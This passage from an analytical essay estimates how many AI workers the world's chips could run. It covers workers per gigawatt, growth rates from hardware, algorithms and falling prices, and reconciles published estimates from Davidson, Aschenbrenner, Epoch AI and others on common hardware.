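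The benchmark's agents replay recorded sessions instead of doing new work, so they can't settle the question. The test also replaces each tool call with a delay, typically about a second. Real agents use additional electricity to run the tools, and may wait much longer for the results. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* now gives total tokens per second per megawatt as the main result, instead of the number of agents. That total includes input read from the cache, so most of it is probably text that agents are rereading.

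### How many workers a gigawatt supports

Power capacity is useful for counting AI workers because companies often announce a data centre's size in gigawatts without saying which chips it will contain. The table below starts from OpenAI's 2025 inference chips, at 1.1 to 1.5 kilowatts each, and applies the methods from earlier sections. We assume that every worker does eight hours of work a day, seven days a week, and that the chips run only inference.

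The last column applies the same figures to the world's AI chips. The 20.2 million H100-equivalents running in March 2026 would have needed about 22 gigawatts, at 1.1 kilowatts each. The 40 million probably running by late 2026 would need up to 44 gigawatts, or around 40 if the new chips are a little more efficient.

| Method | Average watts per worker | Workers per gigawatt | Workers on 40 gigawatts |
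|---|---|---|---|
| A brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s | 1,500–2,100 | 490,000–660,000 | 19–26 million |
| Half an H100-hour per hour of work (Milkweed) | 180–250 | 4–5.5 million | 160–220 million |
| Epoch AI's combined estimate | 75–105 | 10–13 million | 390–530 million |
| Human thinking speed, 380 words per minute | 7–9 | 110–150 million | 4.4–6.1 billion |

If only half of the capacity went to inference, as at OpenAI in 2025, every figure in the last column would halve. Using Epoch's full interval instead of its central estimate would turn the third row into a range from about 22 million to 23 billion workers. Uncertainty about total power matters far less, since even an error of 10 gigawatts would change the count by only a quarter.

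The numbers per gigawatt apply to the mix of chips that OpenAI had in 2025, and they will be too low for newer data centres. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, but memory often limits how fast agents run, so a new chip can raise the number of agents per watt by much more than its FLOP/s suggests. In the Kimi K3 test, a megawatt of Vera Rubin chips supported almost 13 times as many agents as a megawatt of GB300s. Part of that difference comes from the speed chosen for the test, because GB300s would run many more agents if each wrote more slowly.

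### What energy forecasts may miss

Forecasts of AI's electricity use usually start from the data centres that companies are building or the chips they have ordered. This works well for forecasting the next few years, but not for estimating how much electricity AI would need to do a large share of the world's work. That requires multiplying the amount of work by the energy each unit takes. Training can mostly be ignored, because a model that did the work of a billion people would use most of its electricity on inference.

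Doing the work of half the world's 3.5 billion workers would take 1.75 billion AI workers. At 75 to 105 watts each, they would need about 130 to 180 gigawatts, three to five times the power capacity of all the AI chips probably running today. That is roughly 4% to 5% of the world's electricity use, which is about 32,000 terawatt-hours a year, or around 3,700 gigawatts on average. Electricity generation has recently grown by about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 114 gigawatts on average, so powering the AI workers would take between one and two years of that growth, if nothing else used any of it.

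That result depends on how many tokens a day's work takes. Epoch's central estimate works out at about 2.7 million tokens per worker. If a day's work took ten times as many, and the energy per token stayed the same, the same workforce would need 1,300 to 1,800 gigawatts. That is more than a third of the world's electricity, and supplying it would take over a decade at the recent rate of growth. If a day's work took a tenth as many tokens, the workforce would need 13 to 18 gigawatts, less than AI chips already used in March.

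The number of tokens could well rise as AI takes on harder and longer jobs, although better models might offset this by finding solutions in fewer steps. Even if it does rise, electricity use might not rise in proportion, because many of the extra tokens could be cached text, which takes little computation to reread.

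## How fast does the number grow as inference gets cheaper?

The number of AI workers that the world's chips could run grows for four reasons. Companies buy more chips, and each generation of chips does more. Engineers get more out of each chip with better serving software, and developers train smaller models that match older, larger ones. Most published growth rates cover more than one of these reasons, so multiplying two rates can count the same improvement twice.

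### More chips and better chips

Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the rate for 2023 at roughly sixfold. Bogaart and colleagues mention some evidence of a further slowdown since then, but it isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull between generations of chips.

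Those rates describe new chips, but the number of workers depends on all the chips in use. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This average includes the surge of 2023, so it is probably too high for a forecast. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at about the same rate, because recent sales make up most of it. Over two years, the total would grow about sixfold at the lower rate and 11-fold at the higher one.

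The 2.5-fold rate already includes gains from better chips. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. Almost all of that gain came after mid-2024, when buyers began moving to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In Epoch's figures, quarterly spending on chips rose 1.6-fold, from about $39 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Each dollar also bought 1.8 times as much performance, so the total performance of the chips sold rose about 2.8-fold.

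### Why capacity for agents grew faster

The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster because newer chips are also better at tasks other than arithmetic. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li combined the index with chip sales to estimate total capacity.

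Nvidia's B200 and B300 show why such an index is useful. They do 8-bit arithmetic at about the same speed, so they count as equal in H100-equivalents. But in the tests described earlier, the B300's extra memory let a server run almost twice as many agents.

Agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power provided about 1.8 times as much agent capacity as a year earlier. The 4.6-fold figure covers all the chips sold up to mid-2026, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow. In May 2026, Epoch used a lower rate of 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model. It found that total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and computing power 3.4-fold, and reasoned that the slower of the two would determine the long-run growth rate.

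With better serving software, companies can run more AI workers on the chips they already own. Speculative decoding is one example, and SemiAnalysis lists newer tools for moving and reusing stored context. An operator gets each of these gains only once, so a large improvement one year doesn't imply another the next.

### The falling price of a given ability

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measures the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems but only 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well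 for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

A price can fall without any chip running more workers, because a company can cut its profit margin. It can even sell at a loss, as Nils H. Lehr pointed out in a comment on the article. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes in *The Price of Progress*. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To remove the effect of margins, they looked only at open-weight models. Any company can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After also removing the fall in hardware prices, they found that the price fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

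That threefold is a remainder, so it includes anything that saves computation, such as better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and small models trained to imitate large ones. It probably also includes better serving software. Kimi K2.6 shows how large the savings can be. In spring 2026 it scored about as well on Epoch's general index of ability as GPT-5 had the previous August. Based on active parameters alone, the same chips could run roughly 1.6 to 9 times as many copies of Kimi as of GPT-5.

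*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. Using prices for more than 3,000 models, Zhu estimated that the price of a given quality of AI only about halved in a year. The price of any one model fell by about 10%. The estimates differ partly because Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu's index covers models across the market, including many that are poor value. Gundlach and colleagues also found declines that were smaller by almost a factor of two when they included models that weren't the best value.

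Zhu's estimate also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated rate by about two-thirds. For counting workers, it is better to track the cheapest way of reaching a given ability, since a company trying to run as many workers as possible would use it.

### Which rates can be multiplied?

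With computing power from chips growing 2.6-fold a year and better algorithms cutting the computing power needed per worker to a third each year, the number of workers of a fixed ability grows about 7.8-fold a year (2.6 × 3).

Multiplying 2.6 by the 13-fold fall in price would count better chips twice, and the price fall also partly reflects lower margins.

Whether to use 4.6 instead of 2.6 is harder to judge. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for hardware using trends in GPU price and performance. If those trends reflect only arithmetic speed, the threefold gain left after this adjustment still includes savings from larger and faster memory, and using 4.6 would count those savings twice.

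The table starts with chips that could run 1 million workers of a fixed ability and applies each combination for two years.

| Rates used | Growth per year | Workers after two years | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (2.6) | 2.6 | 6.8 million | Leaves out better models and memory |
| Agent capacity (4.6) | 4.6 | 21 million | Leaves out better models |
| Computing power × algorithms (2.6 × 3) | 7.8 | 61 million | May understate gains from memory |
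| Agent capacity × algorithms (4.6 × 3) | 13.8 | 190 million | May count memory twice |
| Computing power × price (2.6 × 13) | 33.8 | 1.1 billion | Counts better chips twice and includes margins |
| Agent capacity × price (4.6 × 13) | 59.8 | 3.6 billion | Counts better chips and memory twice and includes margins |

A reasonable projection is therefore about 60 million to 190 million workers. Double counting can turn that into billions.

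The 13-fold rate is useful instead for estimating how much work a customer can buy. If it continued, a customer with a fixed budget could buy 169 times as much of the same work after two years, and one who also doubled the budget each year could buy 676 times as much. These figures apply whether prices fall because of better chips, better models or thinner margins.

### What slows the growth

In another comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader called Mira argued that the cost of real work should fall much more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, because real work also includes retries, checking and a person's approval. Zhu's results support this. The price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used faster than the price of each token fell.

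Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. In an extreme case they cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

At those rates, the number of AI workers running on the newest model could shrink even as the supply of chips grew. Total computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, but each dollar also buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, so the money invested in chips grows only about 1.7-fold. If the cost of each task triples in a year, the chips can do about 40% fewer tasks with the newest model than they could a year earlier. If it rises 18-fold, they can do 90% fewer. Users can limit this drop by choosing a lower reasoning setting or an older model. The newest models can also do tasks that earlier ones couldn't.

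### Demand for chips

Demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, faster than supply in any of the estimates. Epoch AI estimated demand in May 2026 at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. It multiplied the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI every day by a low and a high figure for each engineer's daily use. The low figure, around 1 million output tokens, was the average use per employee at Meta. The high figure, about 25 million, is what $300 would buy from Kimi K2.6, based on reports that some Apple engineers could spend up to that much on tokens each day.

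With short prompts, the newest Nvidia chips could meet the high estimate of demand five times over. Demand growing tenfold a year would catch up with supply in about a year and a half if supply grew 3.4-fold a year, or in about two years if supply grew 4.6-fold a year. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the same chips could meet only an eighth of the high estimate.

The comparison probably makes a shortage look closer than it is, because much of the growth in tokens comes from agents rereading cached text, which takes little computation. Epoch also didn't know how much of the traffic went to small models. It expected a shortage to raise the price of large models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. It noted that Anthropic had already reduced customers' quotas at busy times.

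A shortage wouldn't change how many workers the chips could run. But it would make each worker more expensive, since a company would have to take the chips from other uses that customers were willing to pay for.

### Flat prices or rising costs?

Forecasts also have to assume something about the cost of running future models. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in 2024, estimated that AI companies could run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers by around 2027. The calculation has four steps:

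- Tens of millions of A100 chips, or their equivalent in newer ones, would cost about $1 an hour each. With 30 million chips, that is $30 million an hour.
- At $30 per million tokens, the price of GPT-4 Turbo at the time, $30 million buys a trillion tokens.
- A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so a trillion tokens an hour matches nearly 170 million people, which Aschenbrenner rounded to 200 million.
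- Keeping half of the chips for experiments leaves about 100 million.

The second step assumes that the best models will cost about as much per token in 2027 as they did in 2024. Aschenbrenner argued that more efficient algorithms would roughly offset growth in model size, and noted that GPT-4 already cost less than GPT-3 had at its release.

Davidson's tenfold growth in parameters with each generation implies that a copy of each new model needs ten times as much compute to run as a copy of the last. That growth would give GPT-5 about 5 trillion parameters, 17 times the highest outside estimate of its active parameters.

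Prices since then have stayed closer to Aschenbrenner's assumption. GPT-4o cost a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4 had at launch, but prices for OpenAI's top models later rose again. GPT-5.5 cost about $30 per million output tokens in spring 2026, the same as in Aschenbrenner's calculation, and GPT-6 Astra costs $50. However, the computation behind each token can grow even when prices are stable. If a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year and margins haven't changed, a price of $50 per million tokens in late 2026 pays for roughly four times as much computation per token as a price of $30 did in 2024.

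Aschenbrenner's number of chips also looks reasonable. Thirty million A100s are equivalent to about 10 million H100s, or a quarter of the AI computing power probably running today.

The weaker assumption is that an hour of human work takes 6,000 tokens. If AI workers used tokens at the rate GPT-5 did on METR's software tasks, half a trillion tokens an hour would support 500,000 to 5 million of them instead of 100 million. So Davidson was right that each worker would need much more computing power, but most of the increase has come from longer reasoning rather than larger models.

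### The first human-level workers and the ones that follow

The cost of a new ability falls fastest just after a model first achieves it. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily in between, the total fall over two years is about 350-fold. They suggest developers can briefly charge extra for an ability nobody else offers, so some of the early fall probably comes from lower profit margins rather than from using less computation. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year and the lowest 1.7-fold.

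The number of human-level workers is therefore likely to be lowest when they first appear. Suppose a developer's chips can run 50,000 of them at that point. If its computing power grows as fast as the world's and algorithms improve threefold a year, it could run 390,000 after one year and 3 million after two. A leading developer might expand faster. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the developer's spending grew fourfold a year, a dollar bought no more computing than before, and algorithms still improved threefold a year, it could run 600,000 workers after one year and 7.2 million after two.

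These projections assume that the developer keeps running workers of the same ability. It might instead use its chips to run a stronger successor that needs more computing power per worker, in which case it could have far fewer than 7.2 million workers but get more done.

Estimates based on the chips that trained a model apply to the first of these dates. Li and Bye look further ahead, to chips produced through 2027, but assume those chips run models from 2026. If the computing power needed for the same ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, those chips could run about three times as many agents with today's abilities after one year, and nine times as many after two.

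## Why do published estimates run from thousands to billions?

Published estimates of the number of AI workers run from about 7,800 to about 3 trillion. Most of the gap arises because the authors count different chips in different years and define a worker differently, not because they disagree about how much computing power AI needs. In the table, "nonstop" means each worker runs 24 hours a day.

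| Estimate | Year counted | Computing power counted | What one worker needs | Hours and speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2016 | Era of brain emulation | Whatever the economy builds | Not specified | Mostly about 1,000 times human speed | Billions, perhaps trillions |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | About 2036 | One training run of 10^30 FLOP | 10^14 FLOP/s | Nonstop, human speed | 300 million for a year |
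| Davidson, 2023 (GPT-4) | 2023 | GPT-4's training cluster | 10^13 FLOP/s | Nonstop, human speed | 300,000 |
| Davidson, 2023 (takeoff report) | Year human-level AI arrives | A tenth of the world's computation that year | 10^16 FLOP/s | Nonstop, human speed | 3 trillion |
| Steinhardt, 2023 | 2030 | One training run of 10^28 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s | Nonstop, human speed | 1.8 million for a year |
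| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | About 2027 | Half of some 30 million A100s | 100 tokens a minute | Nonstop, human speed | 100 million |
| Amodei, 2024 | About 2027 | One training cluster | Not specified | 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions |
| Stewart Hunter and Taylor, 2024 | 2025 to 2034 | Mostly one training cluster | Varies by method | Nonstop, human speed | 7,800 to 39 billion |
| Milkweed | End of 2024 | All Nvidia's AI chips | Half an H100 | Nonstop | 8 million |
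| AI 2027, 2025 | Early 2027 | 6% of one company's chips | A 10-trillion-parameter model | Nonstop, 20 times human speed | 300,000 copies |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | 240,000 to 8 million tokens a day | Eight-hour day | 7 million |
| 01.me, March 2026 | Early 2026 | 60% of the world's AI chips | 100 tokens per second | 40-hour week | 6.8 million |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | 2026 | OpenAI's inference chips | 500,000 tokens a day | Eight-hour day | 20 million |
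| Li and Bye, October 2026 | End of 2027 | Chips made from 2025 to 2027 | One session of a top model | Nonstop | 33 million to 171 million agents |

The 3 trillion estimate comes from Davidson's report on how quickly AI might take off. He supposed that training human-level AI would take 10^36 FLOP, and that developers would use the same amount again to run AI workers that year. His estimate for GPT-4 is 10 million times lower. The human-level case has about 33 billion times as much computation, but each worker needs 1,000 times as much per second and runs for a year instead of 115 days.

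Chan and colleagues estimated 20 million AI workers by dividing the roughly 10^13 tokens that OpenAI can generate each day by 500,000, the average number that models wrote in RE-Bench runs of up to eight hours. They allowed for an error of about a factor of ten either way, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

### The same estimates on the same chips

The next table applies each estimate of what one worker needs to the same hardware, OpenAI's inference chips in 2025. These chips amount to 480,000 H100-equivalents, do about 1.16 × 10^20 FLOP/s of useful work and produce 19 trillion tokens a day. Every worker does an eight-hour day, so a copy that runs nonstop counts as three workers.

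| Estimate | Published result | Restated for OpenAI's 2025 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson (takeoff report) | 3 trillion | 35,000 |
| Stewart Hunter and Taylor (brain method, 2030) | 22 million | 350,000 |
| Li and Bye | 33 million to 171 million | 600,000 to 3 million |
| Steinhardt | 1.8 million | 2 million |
| 01.me | 6.8 million | 2.7 million |
| Milkweed | 8 million | 2.9 million |
| Karnofsky | 300 million | 3.5 million |
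| Epoch AI | 7 million | 7 million |
| AI 2027 | 300,000 copies | 22 million |
| Aschenbrenner | 100 million | 24 million |
| Davidson (GPT-4) | 300,000 | 35 million |
| Chan and colleagues | 20 million | 38 million |

The published results in this table differ by a factor of 10 million, but the restated ones differ by a factor of about 1,100, or 110 without the top row. The order also changes. Davidson's estimate of 3 trillion falls to the bottom because his future workers need so much computing power to run, and his estimate of 300,000 rises almost to the top.

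Some of the conversions are rough. Li and Bye's range assumes about 33 million GB300 chips, enough to run 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents at the 57.5 agents per chip in Artificial Analysis's test. It also counts a GB300 as 2.5 H100s. Amodei's and Hanson's estimates are missing because neither is based on a stated computing requirement per worker.

Estimates can also agree by accident. Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, Milkweed 8 million and 01.me 6.8 million, but Epoch counted one company's chips and the other two counted the world's. Milkweed counted eight times as many chips as Epoch, but its result is close to Epoch's because it assumes that workers run all day instead of eight hours and need more than twice as much computing power for each hour of work.

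### The five methods of *Counting AGIs*

*Counting AGIs* (Stewart Hunter and Taylor, 2024) shows how widely estimates can vary even when the same people make them. For most of their methods, they used the size of future training runs to estimate the available computing power, assuming that each run would last 100 days and that the developer could then use the same chips to run the model. For 2030, they used Epoch AI's projection of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. They tried four rates for how fast a human produces tokens, from typing speed (1.16 tokens per second) to Davidson's allowance, which they took to be 10 words, or 13.33 tokens, per second.

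| Method | Assumption about running cost | Workers in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed ratio | Rises in proportion to training compute | 7,800 to 90,000 with GPT-3's ratio, 52,000 to 5.9 million with GPT-4's |
| 2. Flat cost | Stays at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion |
| 3. Brain | 10^15 FLOP/s | 22 million |
| 4. Chips | 100 times GPT-4's | 20 million to 225 million, or 65 million to 750 million with better use of memory |
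| 5. Ability per token | Methods 1 to 4, with workers needing 10 to 100,000 times as many tokens | 1 to 611 million |

The first method gives the same answer for every year, because a larger training run raises the available computing power and the computing power needed to run the model by the same proportion. GPT-3's ratio of 900 billion to one is three times the 300 billion tokens it trained on. Applying that ratio to 2030 therefore assumes a model trained on no more text than GPT-3. Such a model would need over 100,000 trillion parameters to use up the training compute, and it's hard to see why anyone would build it. Stewart Hunter and Taylor call this method their least appealing.

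The second method starts from ChatGPT's estimated traffic in 2024, about 9 million tokens per second, which is enough for 675,000 workers at 13.33 tokens per second each. The training run expected in 2030 is about 9,000 times as large as GPT-4's, so the method multiplies the number of workers by 9,000. The fourth method starts from 102 million H100-equivalents, each producing 256 tokens per second with GPT-4. It assumes that a 2030 model will have 100 times as many parameters, which cuts the output of each H100-equivalent to 2.56 tokens per second. The two estimates of the developer's total output differ by a factor of about 310, and the assumption about model size accounts for a factor of 100.

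The post contains several slips:

- The formula for the fifth method divides by ability per token, so less able models would give more workers. Its table correctly gives fewer.
- The authors say that this table uses reading speed, 5.28 tokens per second, throughout. The column for the second method uses 13.33, which makes its figures about 2.5 times too low.
- The post gives GPT-4's ratio of training compute to running cost as 59.7 billion or 597 billion. Its own inputs give 6 trillion or 60 trillion. The worker counts are unaffected.

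### Why the averages are so far apart

Stewart Hunter and Taylor report that their estimates from the first four methods average 2.8 billion, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest. Both averages can be reproduced by leaving out the eight estimates that the first method gives for GPT-4 and using the other 36 in the post.

The plain average is higher than 31 of those 36 estimates. Five estimates, all from the flat-cost method for 2030 and later, make up 95% of the total. The largest is 39 billion, so changing the smallest from 7,800 to zero, or to a million, would barely change the average. Trimming removes the five largest estimates, so the average falls 45-fold.

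When estimates differ by factors of thousands, a median or geometric mean is more informative than an ordinary average. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the estimates and converts the result back into an ordinary number, so an estimate ten times too high counts as much as one ten times too low. The median of the 36 estimates is about 43 million and the geometric mean is about 26 million. Adding back the eight GPT-4 estimates lowers both to about 14 million.

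Even these combine estimates for years from 2024 to 2034 and give more weight to methods with more rows, so they aren't forecasts for any particular year. The authors suggest choosing a year and looking at the estimates for it.

They also offer multipliers: 3 because AI doesn't sleep, 4 for several developers reaching human level, and 2 for moving training chips to inference. Together these raise the estimate from 2.8 billion to 67 billion. The last multiplier shouldn't apply to the chip method, which already uses a developer's whole fleet for inference.

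### How 01.me reached 6.8 million

01.me estimated the number of AI workers in the world in early 2026 in three ways. The main estimate is based on the number of chips. The post assumes that there are 6 million H200s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s but have more memory, and that 60% of them run inference. A server with eight H200s produces 3,000 tokens per second at peak and half that on average, enough for 15 workers at 100 tokens per second each.

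The second method divides AI companies' revenue, which was about $90 billion a year, by the cost of a worker's tokens. At $15 per million tokens, a worker producing 57.6 million tokens a month costs $864 a month, so the revenue would pay for 8.7 million workers. At the $25 charged for Claude Opus 4.6, it would pay for 5.2 million. At DeepSeek V3.2's 42 cents, it would pay for 310 million, but the post excludes these workers as not capable enough. The third method divides 10 gigawatts by 650 watts per worker, which gives 15.4 million.

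The revenue method measures what customers were paying for, not what the chips could do. The post estimates that hardware, power and facilities cost about $125 per worker per month. At that cost, $90 billion would support 60 million workers.

The chip method undercounts workers because it includes only those that can run at the same moment. Each works 40 hours a week, so the chips would sit idle for the other 128 hours. If the workers took turns, the same chips could support 28 million of them. The number of chips also looks low. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of March 2026 is 20.2 million H100-equivalents, which would raise the total to about 95 million workers.

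The post projects 1.4 billion workers in 2030 and 72 billion in 2035. In its forecast, developers use efficiency gains to build better models until 2028, and only then to run more copies. Multiplying its figures for chip numbers and model efficiency gives only about 21 billion workers in 2035, so the rest must come from other improvements, such as faster chips and less idle time.

### Which inputs change the answer most?

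The table below varies one input at a time, starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers. That estimate works out to 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 2.7 million per worker. The first row replaces the token calculation with the brain method.

| Input | Range | Workers | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s to match a brain | 10^13 to 10^17 | 35 million to 3,500 | 10,000 |
| Tokens per hour of human work | 4,100 to 1 million | 580 million to 2.4 million | 240 |
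| Chips counted | One cluster of 100,000 H100s to all 16 million running worldwide | 1.5 million to 230 million | 160 |
| Year | 2025 to 2027 | 7 million to 430 million | 61 |
| Tokens read per 1,000 written | 8,000 to 128,000 | 7 million to 175,000 | 40 |
| FLOP per token | 100 billion to 600 billion | 37 million to 6 million | 6 |
| Working hours | Nonstop to 2,000 hours a year | 2.3 million to 10 million | 4.4 |

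The 240-fold range for tokens is the product of three factors. Estimates based on a human pace differ by a factor of about 9, depending on whether they use typing speed or Davidson's allowance. Estimates based on tokens per completed task differ by a factor of 16, from 62,500 an hour for Chan and colleagues to 1 million at the top of Epoch AI's range. The remaining factor of about 1.7 is the gap between Davidson's allowance and Chan and colleagues' figure.

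The range for chips comes mostly from how many chips each estimate chooses to count, since the world total is uncertain by only about a third. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives 12 million to 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. The row for the year uses the 7.8-fold annual growth estimated earlier from computing power and algorithms.

The context range comes from Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6. For programming agents, which reuse cached context, the factor would be closer to 8.

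### Combining the uncertainties

Multiplying all these factors together would give far too wide a range, because that treats every input as wrong in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel, so the logarithm of the combined factor is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the individual factors.

Suppose we have settled that we are counting workers on OpenAI's 2025 inference chips, doing software tasks for eight hours a day. Four uncertainties remain, and we can treat Epoch AI's range for each as a 90% interval:

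| Input | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.75 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Utilisation | 6 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| FLOP per token | 6 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Tokens per hour of work | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The squares add up to about 2.3, whose square root is about 1.5, so the combined range spans a factor of about 32 (10^1.5). Multiplying the four factors directly would give 630. A 32-fold range centered on 7 million runs from about 1.2 million to 40 million. Epoch's published interval, 400,000 to 300 million, is far wider, partly because it also includes the possibility that human thinking speed is the right conversion.

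Knowing the exact number of chips would narrow the range only from 32-fold to 31-fold, whereas knowing the number of tokens per hour of work would narrow it to 13-fold. Measuring how many tokens AI uses on real jobs would therefore improve the estimate more than counting chips precisely.

However, the inputs aren't fully independent. A larger model uses more computation per token but may need fewer tokens, which would narrow the true range. Long contexts lower utilisation and occur in jobs that need many tokens, which would widen it.

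### Facts, definitions and forecasts

Some of the disagreements are about facts that somebody already knows. OpenAI knows how many chips it uses, how many active parameters its models have and what utilisation it achieves. It could also measure how many tokens its agents use on tasks that its staff have timed. Publishing those numbers would resolve most of the 32-fold range. However, nobody yet knows how much computing power the brain has.

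Other disagreements are about definitions, and more data can't settle them. An author has to decide whether a worker rests at night, which human it replaces and what counts as its work. *There Will Never Be Enough Compute* takes an extreme position on what counts as work. It compares what a person sees to a high-resolution 3D video and puts a brain's input at 1.9 million tokens per second. If an AI worker had to process all of that with a 100-billion-parameter model, OpenAI's 2025 chips could have run only about 900 workers. The essay describes its estimate as aggressive and discusses the objection that Tesla's driving software manages with eight cameras of about one megapixel each. Most office work needs much less visual input than that.

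The largest differences between the published estimates come from forecasts. Karnofsky reached hundreds of millions and Davidson reached trillions by assuming training runs thousands to billions of times larger than any so far. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million depends on expert-level AI needing about as much computing power to run as today's systems. If it needed 100 times as much, the same chips would support 200,000.

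Estimates also depend on forecasts of how a developer would use its chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company that trained an AI researcher on a large cluster would need many of those chips for experiments, whereas a common assumption is that it would use the cluster to run millions of copies. AI 2027 forecasts that the leading company will use only 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers in late 2027, and 35% for their experiments. If OpenAI had used 6% of its chips to run workers in 2025 instead of 44%, Epoch's estimate would have been about 1 million.
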